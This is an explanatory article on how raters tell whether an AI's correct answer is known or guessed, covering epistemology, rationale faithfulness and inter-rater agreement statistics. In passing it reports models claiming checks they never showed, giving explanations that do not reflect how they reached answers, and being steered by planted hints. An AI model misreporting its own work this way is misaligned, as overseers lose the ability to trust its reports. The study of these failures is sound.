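# How human raters judge whether an AI system's answer is known or guessed

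## What separates knowing from guessing, and what a rater can see

An AI system can answer a question correctly without good grounds. The most common measure of AI systems, the share of their answers that are correct, doesn't distinguish these answers from ones the system knew, so researchers who want to separate the two often use raters, people who label or score the answers under written instructions.

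Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI systems, includes one about how a mute on the bridge changes a mathematical model of a violin. Part of the question is whether the last of three listed parameters, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. It goes down because the mute adds mass. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that answered "down" but justified it in its written solution by saying that the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is another of the three parameters, so the argument had no bearing on the frequency. A second system that answered "down" because added mass lowers the frequency would get the same one point for correctness.

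The first system's answer was a lucky guess, meaning it was correct, but not because of good grounds or a reliable method.

### Justified true belief

The second system has knowledge and the first lacks it. On a standard philosophical definition, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier (1963) stated this definition in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* in order to attack it. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a man called William tosses a coin and feels sure, for no good reason, that tails will come up. It does, so his belief was true, but he did not know it.

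Justification in this sense means support for a belief, even if the believer has never put that support into words. Most people know that five plus five is ten, though they have never defended that belief and would struggle to do so. An AI system's answer is therefore not a guess just because it comes without an explanation.

Gettier objected that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true by luck. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he doesn't know that he also has ten coins in his pocket. He had strong evidence for his belief, but that evidence was about Jones, and the belief is true because of facts about Smith.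 Philosophers have since proposed many repairs and rival definitions, but none has won wide acceptance.

One of the physics answers that Yeadon and colleagues studied resembles Gettier's case. The question asked how many eigenvalues (characteristic values) of a certain kind lie below 14 in a theory with extra dimensions. The model's solution relied on the false claim that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice. The two supposedly identical values are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the model's count was still right. Smith had good reason to accept his false premise, whereas the model reached its premise through a mistaken inference, so its answer would not count as knowledge even under the definition that Gettier attacked.

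People also dispute whether an AI system has beliefs at all. The definition of a lucky guess covers only grounds and method, so it doesn't settle that question.

### Right answers and sound grounds

Correctness and grounds can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Sound grounds | Unsound grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Knowledge, on most accounts: the second system's answer about the violin | Lucky guess: the first system's answer about the violin |
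| **Wrong answer** | Reasonable mistake: a careful forecast of rain on a day that stays dry | Plain error: a false premise that leads to a false answer |

Smith's belief about the coins shows why "sound" needs a strict definition. His evidence was good by ordinary standards, but his conclusion rested on a falsehood. If his belief is to count as a lucky guess, sound grounds must support the answer and be true wherever the answer depends on them.

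Yeadon and colleagues sorted real answers in a similar way. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a solution, in numbered steps, to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For each solution, they labelled whether the final answer was right and, separately, which step, if any, first contained a false claim. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning, and 83 had a wrong answer and an error.

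Of the 24 solutions, 22 had a valid argument for the answer and should not be counted as lucky guesses. In eight of these, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or later repaired. In seven it was in a side remark, and in seven it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra too small to change the requested result. The other two solutions, the violin answer and the eigenvalue count, reached the right answer without a valid argument. The researchers use those two as illustrations, not to estimate how common such answers are. They also chose questions on which guessing rarely succeeds, leaving out multiple-choice and simple recall questions.

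*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives much larger figures. It examined 10,734 pieces of model reasoning and reported that between 50% and 69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The three models were small and are now old, and "flawed" meant a result below 0.8 on the paper's own reasoning score. The count includes any explanation below that cutoff, even if its faults made no difference to the answer.

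### Four questions for a rater

Studies that bear on knowing and guessing ask their raters different things. Most of the questions come down to one of these:

- Is the answer right?
- Is the rationale sound? (A rationale is the explanation a model gives along with its answer.)
- Did the system use the intended method?
- Does the system know the answer?

A verdict on one of these does not settle the others. The violin answer is right, but its rationale is unsound. A system can also know an answer without reasoning its way to it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three routes to a correct answer: memorization, which is near-exact recall of text the model has met before; comprehension, which uses learned associations that survive rewording; and reasoning, which is a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. One of the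 paper's examples is a test question asking for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which nobody could work out from the question without having met the term. A system that recalls the name has done no reasoning, but it would be odd to call its answer a guess.

Whether a model recalled its answer matters more when the test is meant to measure something other than recall. Nwadike and colleagues observe that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by following a familiar pattern. Both answers could be dependable, so a rater judging knowledge perhaps should not mark them differently, but a rater judging whether the model used the intended method should.

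### What the evidence can reveal

A rater learns least from the final answer alone. Someone who knows the subject can judge whether it is right, and the form of the question gives some idea of how likely a guess is to be right. A random guess is right one time in four when there are four options, and far less often when the system has to supply a number or a formula.

An answer can sound assured without any work behind it, so wording is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, even though a hesitant answer sounds more like a guess. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a model that had to count 37 items answered 36 and claimed "multiple checks" without showing any counting. Among the 697 wrong answers with written reasoning that the paper classified, 434 gave a number that a reader could not derive from that reasoning. None of these was a lucky guess, since all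 were wrong, but they show that a confident description of checking proves little.

If a rationale holds up when a rater examines it, there are good grounds for the answer, but they may not be the grounds the model used. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrasted it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and complained that researchers often conflated the two. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even a correct rationale may be unfaithful, because a model may follow one line of reasoning while its explanation gives another that leads to the same conclusion.

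Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because if people understood the model well enough to judge, nobody would need the explanation. They also warned against taking a user's success as a sign of faithfulness. To show why, they imagined a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input, choosing random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights have no connection with how the system decides. Similarly, when a rater sorts right answers from wrong ones by the look of their rationales, those rationales may have no connection with how the system reached its answers.

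*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether models' explanations of themselves help an observer predict their answers to closely related questions, and concludes that they do. The observer has to predict the model's behaviour, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary users only had to spot correct outputs, so the test avoids the most serious part of their objection. It is still an indirect measure, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions.

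A reasoning trace, the working text a model produces before its final answer, seems like stronger evidence than a rationale because the model writes it first and it can affect what follows. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured that effect by restarting models from successive points in their traces, 50 times at each point, and counting how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike, each suggesting a mistake in the set-up. One left the chance of reaching the model's final answer unchanged, while the other, which uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

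Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone, and the models did far worse than was attainable. Special training helped considerably with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with traces that ended in a right one. No human raters took part, and people might do better, but the result suggests that it is hard to tell from a correct solution whether the model was lucky. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found, across nine models of moderate size, that a model had often reached its answer before the trace stated it, and that the text in between could be plausible narration rather than reasoning that led to the answer.

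A bad reasoning trace also doesn't prove that the answer was a guess. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers swapped the worked reasoning between unrelated school mathematics problems, then trained models on the result. The models still answered 82% of familiar-style problems correctly, though they never produced a valid trace. Luck would not produce that score on such problems, so the models must have used some dependable process that the visible text did not record. The paper also cautions that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. A rater who finds nonsense above a right answer can call the reasoning unsound, but needs other evidence to call the answer a guess.

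Repeated answers can help distinguish knowing from guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case by the philosopher Colin Radford in which Albert, in a quiz on English history, correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the questions right, and Radford concluded that he had learned the dates and still knew them. Other philosophers dispute that, but the run of correct answers clearly provides evidence that no single answer could. With an AI system, a rater can look at many attempts at one question or at answers to neighbouring questions. Many attempts at one question will expose random guessing but not a consistent mistake, since a model that always treats the two eigenvalues as one would get the count below 14 right every time. Asking for the count below 11.8 would expose that mistake, because only one of the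 two values is below 11.8.

A reference answer shows whether a system's answer is correct, provided the reference is itself right. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. A reference answer is also of little use for finding lucky guesses. The researchers had eight language models look for errors in the 237 solutions, with and without the correct answer in view. Seeing the correct answer raised error detection by 30 percentage points where the final answer was wrong. Where the final answer was right, detection changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3), so there was no sign of improvement. A checker that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but would have missed all 24 right answers with faulty reasoning. A full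 reference solution is more useful because the rater can compare steps, but a system may take a valid route that the reference does not contain.

### Expert and non-expert raters

How much of this a rater can use depends on whether they are an expert, meaning someone trained in the subject of the question. Experts and non-experts can both usually mark the final answer if they have a reference answer. A careful non-expert might also catch the fault in the violin solution, where the question is about a frequency and the argument is about an amplitude. But almost anyone without a background in physics would miss the false claim about the eigenvalues.

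Yeadon and colleagues recruited physicists to find the errors in their main set of solutions. Their pilot study suggests that finding errors is much harder than marking answers. Six annotators independently scored 18 solutions. Pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, and 43% on which step was the first to go wrong. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The annotators also rated how coherent each solution was, but 92% of those ratings were the same, and the researchers dropped the item.

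A rater trained in physics can judge whether a solution is sound, but can't tell from that training how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts too readily trust explanations of how a model reached its answer.

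## How agreement between raters is measured

In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of physicists agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. This is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. It is hard to interpret alone, because two people who labelled the solutions without reading them would also agree on some. A chapter of Gwet's statistical handbook, *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, calls such a match a "lucky agreement". Most other measures allow for chance agreement and differ mainly in how they calculate it.

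### Two raters and two labels

Suppose raters A and B each label 100 correct answers from an AI system as "known" or "guessed". They agree on "known" for 70 answers and on "guessed" for 10. Only A says "known" for another 12, and only B does for the remaining 8. Their raw agreement is therefore 0.80.

Cohen's kappa, which Cohen proposed in 1960, is

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

where P is raw agreement and E is the agreement that chance would produce. To find E, Cohen supposed that each rater uses the labels as often as before, but that the two raters' choices have no connection. A says "known" for 82% of the answers and B for 78%, so both would say it for 0.82 × 0.78, or about 64%. Both would say "guessed" for 0.18 × 0.22, or about 4%. E is then 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

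Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed an alternative called AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but with

E = 2m(1 − m)

where m is the average share of answers that the two raters call "known". Here m is 0.80, so E is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.48 / 0.68, or about 0.71.

Now suppose the raters agree that 40 answers are known and 40 are guessed, and disagree on the other 20, with each rater calling 10 of them known. Raw agreement is again 0.80, but E is 0.50 under both formulas, so both coefficients are 0.60.

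| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "known" | 70 | 40 |
| Both say "guessed" | 10 | 40 |
| Raters differ | 12 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Real sets of correct answers may be more lopsided still: in the physics study, only two of 154 lacked a valid argument.

### Why rare guesses lower kappa

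Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The raters disagree on 20 answers in each set. In the balanced set, chance would produce 50 disagreements, so kappa is 1 − 20/50. In the lopsided set, chance would produce about 32, because two raters who both favour "known" will often match by chance, so kappa is about 1 − 20/32.

The lower value reflects a real weakness in the labels. In the lopsided set, at least one rater said "guessed" for 30 answers, but both said it for only 10 of them. In the balanced set, both said it for 40 out of 60. The lopsided set's labels are therefore less reliable for finding lucky guesses.

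Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend checking agreement on each label separately for this reason. Their example is a drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. Raters may disagree about which animals it shows, but they will all agree that it doesn't show a horse, so asking about more absent animals raises raw agreement. Agreement that something is absent can still be valuable, as when engineers inspecting an aircraft correctly leave most of a defect checklist blank.

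In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same label. If the other rater uses a different label even once, kappa is exactly zero, because raw agreement and E both equal the share of items to which the other rater gives the first rater's label. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two annotators checked an AI pipeline's output and judged nearly all of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 for some subsets despite high raw agreement.

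### The dispute over AC1

Gwet regarded results like this as a fault in kappa. In one of his examples, two raters sort 125 people by whether they have a trait. They both say yes for 118 people, disagree on seven, and never both say no. Raw agreement is 94% and AC1 is 0.94, but Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but pools the two raters' label frequencies, is −0.03.

Gwet argued that only some labels are random, so a formula for chance agreement shouldn't treat them all as random. In his model, a rater either knows the right label or picks one by tossing a fair coin, and an agreement is due to chance only if at least one rater tossed. A coin toss produces a match half the time, so E is half the share of items on which at least one rater tossed. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimated it as 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when the labels divide evenly and close to 0 when one label dominates.

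This estimate is the weak step because it assumes that raters who can't tell will divide their labels evenly, when they may all fall back on the common label. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 but describes a case of this. Three raters classified 57 medical trials, and their agreement on the type of trial design was 0.23 by kappa but 0.78 by AC1. According to the paper, the raters lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual "parallel" one. Non-expert raters who call every fluent answer "known" could get a high AC1 in the same way.

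Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2m(1 − m) is the rate at which two raters would disagree if their labels were unrelated and both raters used each label at the same rate. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given raw agreement it rises as the labels become more lopsided. If two raters each call 80% of the answers "known" without reading them, they will agree on about 68% of answers, which makes kappa 0 and AC1 0.53. In Vach and Gerke's example, each rater uses one label 90% of the time and they never agree on the rare one. Their raw agreement is 80%, the lowest possible with those frequencies, and kappa is −0.11 while AC1 is 0.76.

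Some of the evidence for AC1 is circular. Gwet reported that AC1 was less biased than kappa, but Vach and Gerke object that he measured bias against a "true" value defined within his own model. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and also favoured AC1. Its benchmark was the G-index, which for two labels is 2P − 1, where P is raw agreement. Kappa is designed to depart from raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other, so it was bound to do badly against this benchmark.

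Kappa's defenders don't see its low values as an error. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) cites a reply by Kraemer and colleagues that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population. The raters in Gwet's example never agreed that anyone lacked the trait, so the data contain no evidence that they could recognise its absence. In a study of lucky guesses, the raters' whole task is to recognise the rare label, so a low kappa is a fair warning that they may be unable to. It doesn't prove this, since a sample with almost no guesses gives them little chance to show that they can.

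Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, then reporting it with raw agreement, the label frequencies and at least one other coefficient. For a study of lucky guesses, kappa is probably the better main coefficient, reported with the full table of counts.

### More raters, missing labels and ordered scales

Kappa in its original form needs two raters who have both labelled every item. Other designs call for other coefficients.

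| Coefficient | Raters | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Only in extended versions | Yes, in its weighted form |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Only in extended versions | Not in its standard form |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes, with a suitable distance |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Only in extended versions | Yes, in a weighted version called AC2 |

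Fleiss' kappa replaces raw agreement with the share of pairs of raters who agree. If five raters split four to one over an answer, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so that answer scores 0.6. P is the average of these scores over all answers. E is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all raters' labels, so the coefficient extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa.

With three or more raters, "raw agreement" can mean either agreement between pairs or unanimity. Zec and colleagues report a raw agreement of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.88 for whether a trial randomised individuals or communities. A correction for chance can't raise agreement, so the two numbers must come from different counts. They are consistent if all three raters agreed on 48 of the 57 trials (84%), because about 89% of pairs would then agree.

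Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can include answers that only some of the raters labelled, as long as each has at least two labels. This is useful when the questions cover many subjects and each expert can judge only some of them. Lopsided labels can lower alpha just as they lower kappa, and for the lopsided set above both round to 0.38.

Raters may also use an ordered scale, for example five points from "certainly guessed" to "certainly known". Two raters who are one point apart then disagree less than two at opposite ends. *PrivDev* (2026) uses a common set of weights that gives each pair of labels a credit of

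1 − (distance between the labels / length of the scale)²

On a five-point scale, labels one point apart get a weight of 0.94, labels two points apart get 0.75, and labels at opposite ends get 0. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), raters who disagreed about how easy models were to access were always one level apart, and weighted kappa was 0.91, higher than unweighted kappa. These weights can hide a disagreement that matters. If a study counts "probably guessed" as a lucky guess and "unsure" as no verdict, two raters who choose those labels have reached different conclusions, but their labels are one point apart and still get 0.94.

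### The number of categories

Raw agreement tends to fall as categories multiply, because there are more ways to differ. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* describes two methods of diagnosis that sort 223 psychiatric patients into four categories and agree on 59% of them. Merging the categories into "schizophrenia" and "anything else" raises agreement to 78% without changing any diagnoses. Kappa rises only from 0.43 to 0.46, because the agreement expected by chance rises too. Raw percentages are therefore not comparable between questions with different numbers of possible answers. The physicists agreed much less often on the first faulty step than on whether there was an error, but chance would also produce far fewer matches on the step, because a solution has many steps.

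Adding a label that no rater uses leaves kappa unchanged but raises AC1. With q labels, AC1's E is the sum of m(1 − m) over all labels, divided by q − 1. If the raters in the lopsided set could also have answered "cannot tell" but never did, E would halve to 0.16 and AC1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.76. Gwet's handbook dismisses a similar complaint about the G-index, arguing that adding dummy categories to improve a score is malpractice. But "cannot tell" is a sensible option, and a researcher who offers it in good faith also gets the higher score if no rater uses it.

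### Small samples and verbal grades

A coefficient from one sample of answers is an estimate. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of roughly 0.16 to 0.60 in the lopsided set and 0.44 to 0.76 in the balanced set. Both sets contain 100 answers, but kappa in the lopsided set depends heavily on a few guesses. If both raters had labeled three of the ten agreed guesses as known, kappa would have been 0.29.

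Kappa can be almost meaningless in smaller samples. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when one category dominates, expected agreement is close to observed agreement, so a small change in either can change kappa greatly, even pushing it below zero. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models*, raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was 0.00. Zec and colleagues' kappa for the trials that randomised individuals or communities was 0.04, with an interval from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values.

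Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, who acknowledged that it was arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". The interval for the lopsided set runs from "slight", the grade below "fair", to "moderate".

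The grades become more misleading when people apply them to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability coefficients* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) found that agreement on the same diagnoses of personality disorder was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the scale for AC1, because Landis and Koch designed it for kappa and AC1 is usually larger.

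A better standard is the agreement that experts reach on the same task. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate conversations on 21 scales, then compared language models and paid non-experts against the experts' median weighted kappa of 0.58. The experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). The researchers attribute such low values partly to the fact that a transcript doesn't show intentions. A transcript also doesn't show whether an AI system knew its answer, so experts may agree poorly on that too.

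### Agreement and accuracy

Raters can agree and be wrong. Suppose two raters choose between two labels, make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate on both labels. In Gwet's analysis, if their chances of being right are a and b, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items, and so will two who are each right 10% of the time.

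Raters' mistakes are often not independent, because the same cue can mislead more than one rater. In a set of 100 correct answers, 50 might be known and 50 guessed, with confident wording in half of each group. Two raters who label confidently worded answers as known and the rest as guessed will agree on all 100. Kappa and AC1 will both be 1, even though the raters are right about only 50 answers.

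Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be. When two raters give an answer different labels and only one label can be right, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 of 100 answers, they have made at least 20 mistakes in 200 labels, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90%.

To measure raters' accuracy directly, a researcher needs answers whose origin is already known. The researcher can create lucky guesses by picking options at random on a multiple-choice test, having a model write a rationale for each, and keeping the correct ones. They can then mix these with answers that a system consistently gets right when the question is reworded, and count how many guesses the raters catch and how many of the other answers they wrongly flag.

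Another way is to plant a hint in the question and test whether a rater can tell when something other than the evidence steered the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested a language model this way in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, and human raters could take the same test. They added a sentence to medical questions that either made a false clinical claim or simply asserted that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option for 5% of questions without a hint and 49% with the bare assertion. Another model then judged whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered each response, without seeing the hint or the correct answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unhinted answers, it caught up to 78% of the steered ones when it read a reasoning trace, but at most 32% when it read only the final response.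 These best results are probably optimistic, because the judge had been told what to look for, based on patterns from the same data.

A test for lucky guesses would need hints that point to the right option. Linzmayer and Elhadad tried such hints on the models. A small model called R1-14B answered 47% of the questions correctly without hints and more than 88% with them. Many of those correct answers must have depended on the hint, but it takes repeated trials to tell which, because a model's answer can change even when no hint is involved. When the researchers repeated questions that R1-14B had first answered correctly without a hint, 20.5% of its new answers were wrong. The hints would also have to come from an unreliable source, because following a source that is usually right can be good grounds for an answer.

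## Philosophers, computer scientists and the public on when someone knows

Raters can agree on all the facts about an AI system's answer and still disagree about whether the system knew it, because they mean different things by "know". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences between philosophers and computer scientists. They surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 called themselves philosophers and about 38 computer scientists; most of the rest were neither. Among other things, they asked whether language models know things now.

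| | Yes | No | Neither yes nor no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosophers** | 11% | 54% | 35% |
| **Computer scientists** | 34% | 31% | 35% |

The philosophers leaned towards no, while the computer scientists split almost evenly. The 23-point gap in "yes" responses is probably not due to chance, but because the groups are small, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 40 points. Members of each profession also often disagreed with one another. Two of the computer scientists picked at random would give the same response only about a third of the time, no more often than a computer scientist and a philosopher would. Two of the philosophers would match about 42% of the time.

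The question was about language models in general, whereas a rater judges one answer at a time. But a rater who thinks no language model knows anything must either label every answer "guessed" or set that opinion aside. If they labelled every answer "guessed", kappa would fall to zero, however carefully they read the answers.

Models have improved a lot since 2024, and more people might say yes today. But better answers wouldn't persuade a philosopher who said no because they think language models have no beliefs.

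### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues think the disagreement comes from slightly different definitions of knowledge. They asked respondents how far they agreed with five definitions from epistemology, and philosophers and computer scientists preferred different ones. The researchers also restated each definition as a condition that a language model could meet.

| Definition | A language model knows a claim if | Why a lucky guess falls short |
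|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it | A guess isn't part of a system of beliefs |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it | A guess has no justification |
| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | The guess isn't in the bank |
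| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it was aiming at the truth | A guess is right by accident |
| Prediction | The model probably knows, in the "true belief" sense, both the claim and the relevant claims that follow from it | A guess doesn't lead to other correct answers |

Here, a model "believes" a claim if it is much more confident in that claim than in competing claims, for example that the capital of Germany is Berlin rather than Hamburg. Giving the sentence a high probability isn't enough, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

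The "true belief" definition may be the hardest to meet, though it sounds like the easiest. It comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who argued that nobody can hold a belief without holding others related to it. For example, someone who believes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, must also have beliefs about what a prime is. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a requirement to believe everything that follows from the claim. If that requirement is taken literally, hardly any person could meet it either, since nobody has worked out all the consequences of what they believe.

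The "prediction" definition, which the researchers draw from J. L. Austin, is more practical because it covers only relevant consequences and allows for some failures. If engineers edit a model so that it names a new football team for Lionel Messi, the model should also change its answers about his league and the country he lives in. A rater could check this with a few more questions.

The "knowledge as basic" view, associated with Timothy Williamson, holds that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus something else. It is hard to say what this means for a language model. If a model's knowledge bank is everything it outputs, then the model knows its lucky guesses and its errors, although Williamson held that people can know only what is true. The bank could instead be a separate component that stores knowledge, but the researchers knew of nobody who had found one.

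The "virtue" definition deals with cases like Gettier's, in which a belief is justified but true by luck. Linda Zagzebski, who proposed it, imagined a judge who follows a faultless procedure but convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The judge behaved well throughout, but that isn't why the right man went to prison. To apply this definition to a language model, a rater would need to know what caused the answer, which the text may not show. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for differences between recalling a fact and guessing it.

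They take the "justified true belief" definition to mean that the model can provide a rationale, but they leave open which kinds of justification are valid. The lucky guess about the violin came with a rationale, so it counts as knowledge if any rationale will do. Raters using this definition therefore need an instruction that the rationale must be sound.

### One model, two verdicts

Fierro and colleagues also proposed tests for the most relevant definitions and illustrated the tests with a fact about the platypus. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, passed the tests for "justified true belief" and "prediction" but failed the one for "true belief".

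To pass the test for justified true belief, the model had to give a true answer and believe it, so it can only have failed the stricter test by rejecting something that follows from the fact or accepting something that contradicts it. Under the "prediction" definition, such lapses count less against the model, especially when they concern something irrelevant.

Suppose three raters each apply one of these definitions to the same set of answers. Two say that the model knows the fact and one says that it doesn't, but none has made a mistake. Seeing more of the model's answers may not resolve their disagreement, and discussing the case may not either unless one of them asks what the others mean by "know".

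Agreement can also be misleading. Two raters may both label an answer "known", one because the rationale is good and the other because the model answered related questions correctly. They will disagree when the rationale is good but the model got related questions wrong.

Much of the research that Fierro and colleagues reviewed used a looser standard, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". One correct completion is enough, so a lucky guess of "Berlin" counts as knowledge even if the model answers "Hamburg" when the question is worded differently.

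Raters who receive no definition of knowing have to use their own, and the survey suggests that even specialists' definitions will differ. Low agreement between such raters could mean that the answers are hard to judge, or only that the raters are using different definitions. Written instructions can prevent the latter by specifying what the system must be able to do, such as give a sound argument or answer three related questions correctly.

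### What the public counts as knowledge

Most non-expert raters are members of the general public. Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, in *Justified True Belief revisited*, tested how ordinary people use the word "know" in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 1,295 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender and political affiliation. Each participant read 16 short descriptions of a man called Steve and said whether he knew a certain claim. The claim was either that rising nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change or that an astrophysical phenomenon called "Galactic Pulse" exists.

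The researchers varied several details independently. The claim was true or false, and Steve was confident or uncertain. His evidence ranged from many high-quality studies to the word of a few acquaintances in an opposing political party. He was also either open-minded or set in his beliefs, but this made no detectable difference.

| Steve's belief | The claim | His evidence | Estimated share saying he knows |
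|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | True | Weak | 72–74% |
| Confident | False | Any | 47–50% |
| Uncertain | True | Many high-quality studies | 31% |
| Uncertain | True | What friends or acquaintances think | 21–25% |

On average, making Steve uncertain lowered the share who said he knew by 42 percentage points, and making the claim false lowered it by 18. His evidence mattered much less. Replacing the high-quality studies with any of the weaker kinds of evidence lowered the share by 7 to 9 points for astrophysics and by 4 to 6 points for climate change.

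The safer conclusion is that evidence had a small effect overall. The researchers say it had no effect for climate change because none of the differences on that topic was statistically significant. That claim is too strong, since the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small effect and the experiment found no reliable difference between the two topics.

Some rows in the table are consistent with the standard definition. Someone who is uncertain whether a claim is true may not believe it, in which case they don't know it, however good their evidence is. The responses to false claims depart from the definition more clearly. The paper's summary says that more than half of participants attributed knowledge of these claims to a confident Steve. Its own estimates are slightly below half, which is still a substantial share. Some participants may have been using "know" loosely to mean "feel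 sure", as when someone says that a gambler who lost "just knew" he would win. If so, they didn't necessarily think that a person can know something false, but a rater who uses the word this way will still mislabel an answer.

The first row is the closest to a lucky guess, although Steve had some evidence from a few preliminary studies. Nearly three-quarters of participants thought that he knew. If people judge AI systems in the same way, non-expert raters will often label confident answers as known when their support is poor, and hesitant answers as guessed when their support is good. However, Steve was a person, and participants were told how good his evidence was and whether he was right, which a rater usually has to work out.

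### How the question changes the verdict

Some philosophers argue that knowing takes more evidence when more is at stake. On this view, the same amount of evidence might be enough to know who directed a film but not to know a safe dose of a drug. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (Porter, Barr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary people think this way in 17 populations across 11 countries, using 14 languages. The study used two kinds of prompt. In "evidence-fixed" prompts, participants were told what evidence a person had and judged whether the person knew. In "evidence-seeking" prompts, they judged how much evidence the person would have to gather before they knew.

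The stakes had a detectable effect with the evidence-seeking prompt but not with the evidence-fixed prompt. Porter and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about when they should attribute knowledge differ from how they attribute it in practice.

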